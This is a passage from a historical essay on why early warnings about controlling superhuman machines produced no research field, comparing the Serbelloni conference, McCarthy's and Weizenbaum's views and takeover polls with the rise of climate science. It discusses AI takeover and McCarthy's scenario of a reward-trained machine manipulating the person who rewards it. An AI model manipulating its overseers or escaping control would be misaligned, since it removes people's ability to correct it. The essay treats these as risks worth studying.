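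Those who gave reasons for dismissing the warnings did not cite failed forecasts. In 1963 Shannon considered what people would do if machines became cleverer than they were and began to take over. Judging by the machines he knew and the difficulty of programming general problems, he thought this was "a long way in the future", if it ever happened.

McCarthy gave a different reason in a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*. He was sure that machines would eventually do any intellectual task that people can, and that people could keep them from getting out of hand if they wanted to. But he thought there was "little that can or should be done about this now", because methods of control should be based on a better understanding of intelligence. He also called theoretical progress "disappointingly slow", but he did not use that as an argument against the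 danger.

The first AI winter is hard to date, and in America it was fairly mild. Some histories begin it in 1973, with Lighthill's report and a fall in American defence funding. But the computer scientist Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", and the leading American laboratories kept most of their military funding.

The second boom came from expert systems, programs that applied the rules specialists used in one narrow subject. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, before the second winter set in. The boom did not revive the question of how to control thinking machines. Good was still writing about such machines in 1982, but his work again attracted no research programme.

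This boom is a less clean test, because it was mostly about useful products. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. The discount may partly explain why there were so few. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that success could take five to 500 years. In 1984 senior researchers held a panel to warn their colleagues against raising expectations too high, and its moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of the danger of an "AI Winter". Researchers trying to avoid exaggeration had little reason to speculate about machines taking over.

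The failed forecasts probably prolonged the neglect from the mid-1970s by making AI researchers reluctant to discuss superhuman machines at all, but they can't explain how the neglect began. The weakness of the machines fits the dates better, because machines were already weak in 1950 and remained so through both booms.

### A wrong date and a sound warning

A failed forecast can discredit a warning without showing that it is false. Suppose an engineer says that a dam will break in the next great flood, and that the flood will come by 1978. If no flood comes by then, the engineer was wrong about the date, but the dam is no stronger. Good likewise made separate claims about when the intelligence explosion would come and whether people could control the machines once it did. He was wrong that it would come in 1978, but that error had no bearing on the question of control.

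It was still reasonable for people to trust his sense of timing less. Funders have to judge which problems are urgent, and missed dates are evidence about that. But it would be a mistake to conclude that thinking machines weren't dangerous just because they weren't coming soon.

### Forecasts since 2025

Unlike Simon, recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

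Todd had been more bullish than most forecasters. In 2025 he estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed that figure by July. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

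Eighteen months is a short period, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, including several of his own. But the forecasts about mathematics were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent thought AI would not solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October, as Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

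## The 1972 Serbelloni conference and the incentives to postpone

In June 1972 ten men, nine of them from computing, met beside Lake Como to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. They named loss of control as one of the dangers, then agreed that the field needed more time to develop and made no commitment to further work. Worry about research funds may have softened the discussion, but it poorly explains the decision to wait. John McCarthy, whose laboratory was not short of money, had already given technical reasons for waiting, and he seems to have believed them.

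### The meeting on Lake Como

Donald Michie proposed the conference and spent nearly two years arranging it with the Rockefeller Foundation, which hosted it at the Villa Serbelloni from 11 to 15 June. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the foundation's archive and Michie's papers. Besides Michie and McCarthy, the group included Cordell Green of Stanford, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM and Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, came as a "lay assessor".

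Powell lists McCarthy under MIT, but that spring he was writing to Michie on Stanford computer science letterhead. She corrects a more serious mistake by Margaret Boden, who wrote in a 2016 book on AI that McCarthy had refused to attend.

The group was narrow. The villa's director, William Olson, wrote that it badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie insisted that his wife, Jean Hayes Michie, a psychologist at Strathclyde University, was a genuine member of the conference, but Olson counted her among the wives, and Green left her out of his written outline of the discussions.

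Michie's reading list was narrow too. It included a 1965 paper by Good, a close friend of his from Bletchley Park, and two technical papers that did not mention social effects. The papers Powell describes do not include Wiener's 1960 article in *Science*, which dealt with the conference's subject more directly than almost anything else in print. Michie did include an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued that human problems needed human answers.

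Michie justified the conference to the foundation with a paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found Michie's department at Edinburgh. Gregory argued that whether to use a machine as a judge was a moral question, which nobody could settle by adding up the machine's results. At the villa, however, Michie gave everyone a questionnaire about the future to fill in on the first day and again on the last. They were to give dates and estimate the size of various risks, including an "ultimate 'take-over'".

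### The dangers and the countermeasures

According to Green's outline, which Powell found among Michie's papers, the dangers they discussed included these:

- People might lose their freedom as machines took over decisions.
- They might lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic networks running a city might disregard human values.
- Political megalomaniacs might use machine intelligence for their own ends.
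- Even a democracy might become tyrannical, with better means of watching, persuading and coercing people.
- Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence.

The list is impressive for five days' work. A city network that disregards human values resembles Wiener's bottle factory, and the competition between countries made Good despair in 1998.

The proposed countermeasures were much less developed. Green's outline suggested that the state could monitor and control access to large databases. Michie, describing the meeting in *Nature* the following February, proposed ways of auditing programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. These ideas are sensible, and some resemble ordinary computer science. But nobody said what an auditor should look for, or how one program could check whether another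 was serving its owner's purpose, so a graduate student who wanted to start work would first have had to define the problem.

Powell criticises the group for hardly considering whether to limit its own research. The group did not list the prospect of people merging with computers into "mixed societies" among the dangers, because it thought this might be good or bad.

They all signed a cautious statement. It acknowledged that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time before it was "developed to any significant degree". The statement did not promise any further work.

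### McCarthy's case for waiting

In a letter to Michie on 21 April 1972, McCarthy had set out what he would argue. He began by saying that people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way, but that nobody knew when. He thought fundamental discoveries were still missing, perhaps ones requiring a Newton or an Einstein, and that the work might take five years or five hundred. His forecast was better than Simon's or Good's because he admitted how little anyone knew.

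McCarthy did not expect people and robots to live as equal partners, as they do in science fiction, because a machine that equalled a human would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a faster computer does not always reason much better, as chess programs were showing at the time. But if he was right, people would have only a few years after meeting a machine as intelligent as they were before they had to deal with a far more intelligent one.

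McCarthy also thought machines were unlikely to want freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately program such human motives into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have the machine tell people how to reach their goals within stated constraints. People would then choose what to do, with safeguards to make sure they understood the consequences. This is a fair reply to stories about robots that long to be free, but it does not answer Wiener, who had not assumed that machines would have such desires.

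The best counterexample comes later in the same letter. McCarthy wanted researchers to reach AI by understanding intelligence and programming it. He contrasted this with building a system that improves itself in ways no human understands, which he thought might be dangerous without precautions. If the designer rewarded such a machine by pressing a button, it might be easier for the machine to control the designer than to please him, even if it had no desire for power.

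McCarthy did not pursue this, because he considered existing work of that kind "too primitive to be dangerous". He was right about the machines of 1972, but their weakness was no reason to leave them unstudied. A weak program that learns from rewards is about the safest subject for finding out when a machine starts to manipulate whoever rewards it.

McCarthy's confidence also depended on the field adopting his own approach, symbolic AI. As Powell points out, researchers later largely abandoned it for neural networks. People train these networks without understanding most of what changes inside them, and McCarthy had thought that this kind of method might need precautions.

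He then argued that policy on human-level AI could wait, since anyone who understood it well enough to build it would know far more about the consequences. The argument is sound for laws, because no legislature in 1972 could have written useful rules for a machine that nobody could describe.

This is a bad argument for postponing research, because research takes time. Suppose that reliable safeguards take ten years to develop. Work begun in 1972 would produce them by 1982, but if work began only once somebody knew how to build the machine, they would be ready in time only if nobody used it for another ten years. Waiting was risky by McCarthy's own estimates, since he thought the machine could arrive in as little as five years and pull far ahead one computer generation later.

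McCarthy added that one of the first questions to ask an intelligent machine would be how different policies for using it would turn out. This proposal was circular in the same way as Good's reliance on a docile machine.

The rest of the letter is less relevant to control. McCarthy thought the biggest unknown was what AI would do to human motivation. He considered whether scientists should refuse its help, as mountaineers don't land on the summit by helicopter, but decided that humanity's problems were too urgent to refuse it. He expected the modest AI of the near future to change society less than computer terminals in the home would, which was a good guess for the next few decades. He ended by doubting that the conference was worth holding, since the participants might "just waste each other's time".

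### The poll of 67 computer scientists

Some of McCarthy's colleagues were more worried. In the *Nature* article, Michie also reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question on the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. If all 67 answered, roughly 30 thought the danger was worth taking seriously. Most of those polled also expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture, so some probably held both opinions.

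AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie explained little about his methods, and leaves open whether he ran the poll himself. Powell's archival work largely settles that he did, because she identifies the poll as the questionnaire he had used at the villa. It remains unclear how he chose the 67 respondents.

The natural comparison is with the much larger survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran in October 2023 and reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The results come from the first released version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

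| | 1972 poll | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 67 British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence | 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues |
| What they judged | The risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs | The chance that advanced AI leads to outcomes as bad as human extinction |
| How they answered | In words, such as "negligible" or "substantial" | As a probability |
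| Result | About half said negligible, most of the rest substantial | Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance |

The figures can't show that opinion has hardly moved in fifty years, with about half the field worried each time, because respondents may have been worried about different things. Machines could take over human affairs without killing anybody, and a person could cause a disaster with AI that never escaped anyone's control. "Substantial" might also mean 5 per cent to one person and 40 to another. The median answer in 2023 was only about 5 per cent, a figure repeated in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a question posted on an internet forum.

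The wording of such questions matters greatly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to the 2023 survey on these grounds. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) argues that asking people for the probability of a predefined catastrophe steers them towards extreme answers. It cites a University College London survey in which researchers answered in their own words, and only 3 per cent raised such fears. But an open question mostly records what comes to mind first, and somebody who worries most about misinformation may still think extinction possible. Michie's question named the danger, so his poll is closer to the 2023 survey in this respect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further round in 2024, whose results were not yet out in October 2025.

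One difference between the two is probably real. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks should have a higher priority, while Michie reported no such agreement. In 1972 a computer scientist could apparently call the danger substantial without thinking anyone should work on it.

### Whether money changed the agenda

Powell argues that calling 1972 "too early" was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding. Her evidence is mostly about Michie and depends on the order of events.

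In April 1971 Michie planned a conference on "the social responsibility of the machine intelligence researcher". He wrote to the foundation about possible threats to man, including unemployment, damage to people's image of their own intellect, and military dangers. He proposed no discussion of benefits. By February 1972 he knew that James Lighthill was reviewing British AI research and that the review was likely to move money away from work like his. He wrote that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

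By the time of the meeting, "implications" had replaced "responsibility" in the title, and the terms of reference covered both good and bad applications. Green's outline gave roughly equal space to benefits, including help for artists and composers, a richer mental life for ordinary citizens, and an "overwhelming" contribution to science.

This is suggestive, and Michie, who was defending his laboratory, would have had an obvious reason to want some benefits recorded. But Powell quotes no letter in which he gives that reason, and she concludes only that Lighthill's review "might have influenced" him. The change could also have come from the other participants, or from the ordinary feeling that a discussion of any technology should include its benefits.

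Along with the benefits, the outline lists at least six dangers, compared with the three Michie had named in 1971. The danger of losing control appears twice. Powell quotes nothing from the outline about unemployment or the military, which is curious because Green and Taylor had both worked for the Defense Department.

The explanation from incentives also predicts a gap between what researchers said privately and what they published, and there is a small one. In *Nature*, Michie left out the megalomaniacs, the democratic tyranny and the competition between countries, all of which are in the unpublished outline. He kept the warning that city dwellers might come to depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control, and he printed the poll on takeover. If he was trying to protect his funding by playing down the control problem, he probably would have left these out too, especially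 in such a prominent journal and with Lighthill's report about to come out.

The explanation fits McCarthy even less well. Powell herself attributes his caution more to his optimism about AI than to money. The British review posed no threat to his laboratory, and in 1973 he gave much the same reasons for waiting as he had in his letter. A copy of the letter reached the foundation's files, so it was not wholly private, but there is no sign that he said anything different elsewhere.

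The charge of disingenuousness also depends partly on a doubtful quotation. Powell quotes McCarthy as saying it was "too early to speculate", which sounds absurd given how freely he speculated. She took the phrase from the same page of Boden's book where Boden wrongly says he stayed away. In the letter, McCarthy wrote that policy could wait, which is a different and more reasonable claim.

The wider record before 2000 looks similar. Minsky talked about machines taking over and continued to run a military-funded laboratory. Arthur Samuel and Thomas Watson of IBM had an interest in calming fears about computers, but Watson disclosed this interest and Samuel gave arguments that anyone could check. Researchers do not seem to have suffered much for mentioning the danger, but it is harder to find anyone who would have funded them to work on it.

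### Michie's attempts to reconvene the group

In *Nature*, Michie described the Serbelloni meeting as an early stage of a study that would take several years. In 1973 he asked for £4,000 to spend two years studying the social implications of machine intelligence, consulting the same group and some additional experts. Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea.

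He then tried to hold another meeting, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976. Each time he failed to find enough money or enough participants. By then most of his correspondence on the subject was with Balfour, the banker. Powell describes him as frustrated with the computer scientists. He began looking elsewhere for what he called "broadening influences", and invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and Shirley Williams, then a Labour cabinet minister. He also separated the planned meeting from his regular workshop on machine intelligence, partly because the workshop's participants weren't interested.

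In 1977 he raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad. Some time before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include the social side of AI. The only preliminary reading he recommended was a paper reporting a survey of researchers about the future, similar to his own questionnaire.

These failures are better evidence about incentives than the change in the agenda is. Michie was well connected and ran one of the best-known AI groups in Britain, and the sum he needed was small. Nobody had to suppress the subject, because his colleagues had programs to write and grants to renew, and another week of discussing dangers would have helped with neither. But Michie was also inviting them back without a new result or method to offer, so the lack of a workable problem may have discouraged them as much as the lack of money.

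### Weizenbaum's book

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist whom Michie had put on his reading list, was the best-known critic of AI in the 1970s. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Users confided in it even though it understood nothing, and his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. Weizenbaum was alarmed that so simple a program could affect normal people this way, and more alarmed when Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist he had worked with, wanted to use such programs for treatment.

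Joseph Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the argument to three steps. First, it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. Second, computers can never fully understand human problems, because part of human experience cannot be put into any language. Third, it is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding people and sympathizing with them.

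Weizenbaum also warned that many programs had become too complicated for anyone to understand, so that managers, doctors and officers no longer felt responsible for decisions that came out of a computer. He said that in Vietnam, officers who had no idea how their computers worked had in effect let the machines choose which hamlets to bomb.

Weizenbaum's warning about losing control was unusual because the machines could be stupid. People would hand them the decisions anyway, whereas in Good's account people lose control because the machine is brilliant. Weizenbaum's warning was more urgent than Good's because the machines he described already existed.

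In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum quoted his own statement that he could see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle reach. He thought that intelligence would always be alien to ours in some human matters, because a computer cannot grow up among people as a person does. Someone worried about control might have found this the most disturbing idea in the book, but his critics mostly argued about other things.

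### The reviews

In a hostile review, McCarthy called the book "moralistic and incoherent" and accused Weizenbaum of a "more-human-than-thou" attitude. He said that using a program for psychotherapy would be moral if it cured people. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy repeatedly attributed the book's positions to "new left" politics and told outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum called this "bizarre and absurd".

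One of their disagreements was about facts. Weizenbaum had written that governments would use computers that recognised speech to listen in on conversations. McCarthy took him to mean that the Defense Department was funding the research for that purpose, and called the claim baseless. Weizenbaum replied that he had said no such thing, and that the department saw the research as a step towards an automated battlefield. He added that *The New York Times* had reported in August 1975 that the National Security Agency was already intercepting nearly all cable and telex traffic and sorting it by computer. He thought the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet follow speech.

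Other reviewers were less angry. Benjamin Kuipers, an AI researcher, thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh attacks on his field. Michie, although he had recommended Weizenbaum's article to the group at the villa, wrote of "Weizenbaum's demagogy" and declared his faith in reason and the growth of knowledge. Powell thinks Michie and Weizenbaum had more in common than this suggests, since both worried about programs that nobody could understand.

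Joshua Lederberg, the Stanford geneticist who had helped develop DENDRAL, reviewed Weizenbaum's book in *Weizenbaum book* (1976), a message to McCarthy. He accepted that judgement and compassion might depend on having lived as a human being, but regretted the book's attacks on colleagues, which relied on things they had written twenty years earlier. He also made a better point about control than most of Weizenbaum's opponents did. He expected programs to grow beyond their authors' designs, and said that nobody should trust one just because its designers had been clever and that each would be "another experiment, to be validated only by experience".

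Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, did the most to turn the warning into questions programmers could work on. He complained that Weizenbaum wanted scientists to give up research with unforeseeable side effects, which would rule out almost anything interesting. He said Wiener had raised the same concerns in a less inflammatory way. Then he asked how a program could give a manager enough information to take responsibility for its output, and how it could make its own limits clear. But both questions concern a program that advises someone who has time to think the advice over, and answering them would not have helped with Wiener's fast machine or McCarthy's reward button.

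The Stanford AI laboratory published the reviews by Buchanan, Lederberg and McCarthy together as a technical report in November 1976, according to the catalogue entry *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* (Knuth, Buchanan and colleagues, 1976). No earlier warning had drawn such a full answer from AI researchers. Weizenbaum got this answer by attacking them by name, but the attacks also gave them something to discuss besides his argument.

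### What dissent cost Weizenbaum

Weizenbaum's career did not suffer much. According to The Independent's *Professor Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), MIT gave him two years' leave from 1972 to write the book, which became a bestseller. He remained a professor there until 1988, twelve years after it came out. MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85* also lists posts at Harvard, Stanford, Berlin and Hamburg. MIT paid him to write a book attacking military computing even though it depended heavily on military money.

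The personal consequences were worse. Weizenbaum fell out with his friend Colby, and his daughter Miriam told Smithsonian magazine that he felt very alienated at MIT. In a 1983 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, whose book he had reviewed, called him "the Torquemada of computing", after the Spanish inquisitor. The next year he debated Michie on British television. Tebbutt (1984), in *Good Data Going Bad*, a column in a computer trade paper, found Michie smug and Weizenbaum defeated, but thought Weizenbaum had a point.

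Loeb (2021), in *The Lamp and the Lighthouse*, disputes the common picture of Weizenbaum, who called himself a heretic, as a lone prophet. Weizenbaum corresponded with Lewis Mumford, the historian who had warned about systems escaping their managers' control, and had allies among critics of technology outside computing. He was isolated mainly among computer scientists, the people who could have done technical work on the problem.

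He also had tenure, which MIT gave him within four years of his arrival in 1963, well before he published his criticism in *Science* in 1972. This would fit if dissent was risky for people without a secure post, but one career can't establish that, especially as his views were still changing when he got tenure. There is no comparable case of a junior AI researcher pressing the same warning in the 1970s, perhaps because younger people kept quiet or because few of them agreed with him.

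## Climate science, where early warnings did build institutions

Warnings about carbon dioxide are about as old as warnings about thinking machines, and for years they had little more effect than those did. But by 1988 governments had set up a permanent international panel on climate change, while there was still no research field devoted to controlling machines. This seems to be mainly because climate scientists had something to measure. They could also use stations, computers and international agreements from weather forecasting, which governments already paid for.

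### A gas that somebody could measure

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer and amateur climatologist, argued in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938) that people were already warming the earth. He estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years. He thought three quarters of it was still there, warming the world by 0.003°C a year, and he used records from 200 weather stations to show that temperatures had risen.

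Callendar's paper received little attention, according to ASME's *The Engineer Who Discovered Global Warming*. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011) note in *The Sky is Rising!* that he thought a little warming would be fine, which made the paper an odd warning. He was right that the gas had increased, but probably wrong about the cause of the warming he saw, because scientists now think the human effect did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. Climate in 1938 was much like thinking machines after Turing's talks, in that one man had made a striking claim and hardly anyone had responded.

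Callendar had relied on scattered measurements from around 1900 and 1935. In *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (1957), the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess wrote that the increase in carbon dioxide was still small but might become significant if fuel use kept growing exponentially. They called the existing data inadequate for measuring future changes and pointed to an opportunity to collect more during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when several thousand scientists from 67 countries studied the planet. TIME's *One Big Greenhouse*, written before the programme began, reported that Revelle had "not reached the stage of warning against this catastrophe", but that he and his colleagues meant to keep watching. He was less alarmed than Good would be in 1965, but he knew what to do next and who might fund it.

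Revelle hired Charles David Keeling, a young geochemist, to measure carbon dioxide in the air. *Money for Keeling* (2024), an essay by the historian Spencer Weart for the American Institute of Physics, explains why this was hard. Readings from a network of 15 Scandinavian stations had varied widely from day to day, because a factory, a forest or a flock of sheep upwind could change them. Keeling built a more precise instrument from a design published in 1916, took it to the wildest places in California and kept getting the same number, which showed that the air had a stable base level of the gas.

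For the Geophysical Year, Keeling used infrared gas detectors that small firms had developed for industry. He put one in a weather observatory on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, where continuous measurements began in March 1958, as Air & Space Magazine's *The Enduring Climate Legacy of Mauna Loa* recounts. The measurements soon showed a yearly cycle, as northern plants took in carbon dioxide each summer and released it in winter. In 1960, using two full years of readings from Antarctica, Keeling published evidence that the underlying level was rising.

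His son Ralph, also a geochemist, later argued that the frequency of the measurements was what mattered. In a passage quoted in Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008), he wrote that the continuous records became convincing within a few years, but that this would have taken decades if scientists had measured carbon dioxide only as often as they surveyed the circulation of the North Atlantic.

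Keeling had a doable problem, which he could work on without settling whether a warmer world would be a disaster or when it would arrive. Nobody had found a similar first step for Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### Budgets meant for other things

Almost all of Keeling's funders supported him for reasons other than fear of global warming. His early money came from a smog foundation created by car and oil companies, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Geophysical Year. The Weather Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards paid for the observatory, and the Navy supported the work in Antarctica. In the 1960s the American government also created major agencies for space, the atmosphere and the oceans (Weart, 2018, *Government*). A scientist turned down by one of these bodies could apply to another.

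Keeling often had to fight for money to continue his carbon dioxide measurements. By November 1958 the International Geophysical Year's funds were so low that Suess gave up about $10,000 from his own project to keep the measurements going. When Congress cut the Weather Bureau's budget in 1963, Keeling saved his programme by appealing to the National Science Foundation, whose officials later told him that they would not support "routine monitoring" indefinitely. The annual sum at stake was barely $200,000. The programme is still not safe. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) reported in August that the Trump administration had proposed cuts that would close the Mauna Loa observatory, although Congress had until then left NOAA's budget largely intact.

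Keeling's measurements on Mauna Loa cost about $100,000 a year in the 1960s, a fraction of what MIT's AI group received, so a general lack of money can't explain why nobody studied the control of machines. But Keeling's sponsors could get something they wanted from his work, such as knowledge of the oceans or of air pollution, even if the climate never changed. Michie had no such by-product to offer when he asked for money to study the social effects of machine intelligence.

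In November 1965 President Johnson published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Five years of Keeling's data made possible its appendix on carbon dioxide, written by Revelle, Keeling and three others. Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the appendix the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policy-makers. John Pierce, the critic of machine translation, was a member of the parent committee.

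The panel could give figures, which Climate Files' *1965 President’s Science Advisory Committee Report on Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* summarises. Carbon dioxide in the air had risen by 1.36 per cent between 1958 and 1963. The panel expected a rise of close to 25 per cent by 2000, perhaps enough to cause "marked changes in climate". Bay Planning Coalition's *LBJ and Roger Revelle 1965 Special Message* (2015) gives the panel's full range as 14 to 30 per cent and the actual rise as 15.5 per cent, and calls the forecast remarkably prescient. That is a little generous, since the actual rise was near the bottom of the range and well below 25 per cent, but the forecast was still much better than most forecasts about AI from those years.

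Revelle's panel could look 35 years ahead, much further than the commission on automation, because it could project fuel use and the measured rate of increase in atmospheric carbon dioxide.

Johnson asked government departments how they would respond to the report, but his covering letter was about dirty air, water and soil and did not mention climate. The panel supported measuring carbon dioxide "for at least the next several decades", but this secured only the bare minimum of funding for the next few years. By then the warning had reached the president and led to some research, but had changed little else.

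### Models that people could check

By the late 1970s scientists agreed that carbon dioxide was rising, and the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how much warming would follow. The Academy gathered nine scientists at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, for five days in July 1979. Jule Charney of MIT, a leading expert on the mathematics of the atmosphere, chaired the group.

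Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started from simple physics. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts of heating to each square metre of the earth, a quantity they called Δ*Q*. The planet then warms until it gets rid of the extra heat. If it sheds *λ* more watts per square metre for every degree of warming, the final warming is

Δ*T* = Δ*Q* / *λ*

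*λ* is the difficult term because warming changes other things that affect the heat balance. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Both effects make *λ* smaller and the warming larger.

| What the calculation includes | *λ*, in watts per square metre per degree | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
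| Temperature alone | 4 | 1°C |
| Also more water vapour | 2 | 2°C |
| Also less snow and ice, with an allowance for uncertainty about clouds | 1.7 ± 0.8 | 1.6 to 4.5°C, with 2.4°C likely |

The group then compared these figures with five computer simulations of the whole atmosphere. Syukuro Manabe's team at a government laboratory in Princeton had produced three and James Hansen's team at NASA two, using independently built models. Charney's group judged that Manabe's models underestimated some of the feedbacks and Hansen's overestimated them, so they took 2°C from Manabe's results as a lower bound and 3.5°C from Hansen's as an upper bound. To allow for error, mainly because of high clouds, they lowered the bottom by half a degree and raised the top by a full degree. This gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with the most probable value near 3°C.

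Charney's group called its bounds "at best informed guesses", and the models were crude. Neither team's model included ocean currents that carried heat, and the treatment of clouds was one of the weakest parts. Only one of the five simulations had been published. But critics could identify exactly which part of the calculation they thought was wrong. Charney's group itself pointed out that another team's figure for Δ*Q* was 1.5 to 2 times too large. Critics could not check Good's paper in this way, because he never put a number on how much each machine would improve the next.

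People could also check the estimate against events. Over the next forty years, carbon dioxide rose by about 21 per cent and the world warmed by about 0.66°C. The Conversation's *40 years ago scientists predicted climate change and hey they were right* calculates that this is consistent with about 2.5°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. The match is looser than it looks, because Charney's figure was for the warming after the oceans had finished responding, and other gases also affected the temperature.

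The group thought the deep ocean might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so by the time anyone noticed a change, a much larger one might be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the academy's climate board, wrote in the foreword that a "wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". McCarthy had given the opposite advice about machines seven years earlier. Neither he nor anyone at the Villa Serbelloni had tried to estimate how long safeguards would take to develop.

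### Weather services and the road to the panel

Weather crosses borders, so forecasters need readings from neighbouring countries. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), another essay from Weart's history, traces their cooperation to an International Meteorological Organization created in 1879. Its successor, the World Meteorological Organization, soon became a United Nations agency. In the 1960s an American, Harry Wexler, and a Russian, Victor Bugaev, organised a World Weather Watch that worked throughout the Cold War. A global research programme followed in 1967, intended mainly to improve forecasts but also to study climate.

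These arrangements helped scientists even when they disagreed. In 1971 experts from 14 countries met in Stockholm and could not agree on whether greenhouse gases were warming the earth or particles of pollution were cooling it. But they warned of dangerous climate change within a century and asked for a large international programme to monitor the environment. Their report was required reading for delegates to the United Nations environment conference held there in June 1972, which led to a new UN Environment Programme.

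Michie's group met beside Lake Como during that same conference. Like the climate scientists, its members thought they needed to know much more. The climate scientists could ask for more measurements, and an official body that could act on the request was about to meet. Michie's group had no programme to propose and nobody in particular to send one to.

Climate research was still a small field. Scientists published only about 75 papers on climate change in 1975, and funding was flat in every country. But the field had institutional support. In 1979 the World Meteorological Organization and the International Council of Scientific Unions started a World Climate Programme. They then joined the UN Environment Programme in organising a series of meetings in Villach, Austria.

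The 1985 Villach meeting brought together experts from 29 countries. What surprised them most was a calculation that methane and other gases would together warm the earth about as much as carbon dioxide, so changes expected in a century might come within their own lifetimes. Because the scientists did not represent their governments, they were free to suggest policy. They asked governments to take account of climate change in controlling emissions and to consider a global convention. By the end of the meeting, they had become something like what political scientists call an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who advise policymakers.

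Climate warnings had reached the White House before the 1985 Villach conference. President Johnson received one in 1965, and the White House later requested the Charney report. The International Science Council overlooks both when it says that the issue had not left scientific journals and conference rooms until Villach. The conference turned separate national studies into a shared international position.

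In 1986 the three organisations behind Villach set up a small advisory group on greenhouse gases. The next year a workshop at Bellagio, the town where Michie's group had met, proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. In 1988 a conference in Toronto went further and called for cutting emissions to about 20 per cent below the 1988 level by 2005.

These demands worried some governments. Several American agencies wanted a treaty, while conservatives in the Reagan administration feared what independent scientists might say next and also opposed putting a UN body in charge. Both sides could accept a panel whose members represented governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began work in 1988, and it could publish a report only if every participating government accepted the wording. According to a bibliography prepared for Open Philanthropy, government representatives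 could also influence which scientists took part.

Weart thinks the unanimity rule was meant to paralyse the panel. But most of the delegates were scientists who felt that an objection needed a reason, and once governments had agreed to a statement, they could hardly dismiss it. So one of the most influential bodies in the history of science advice exists partly because politicians wanted to restrain the advisers. No comparable group was warning about thinking machines, so governments had no similar advice to control.

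### The same five factors in machine intelligence

| Factor | Climate science | Machine intelligence in 1958 | In 1979 | In 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity people could measure regularly | Carbon dioxide, from 1958 | Results at checkers | Playing strength in chess | Chess strength and sales of expert systems |
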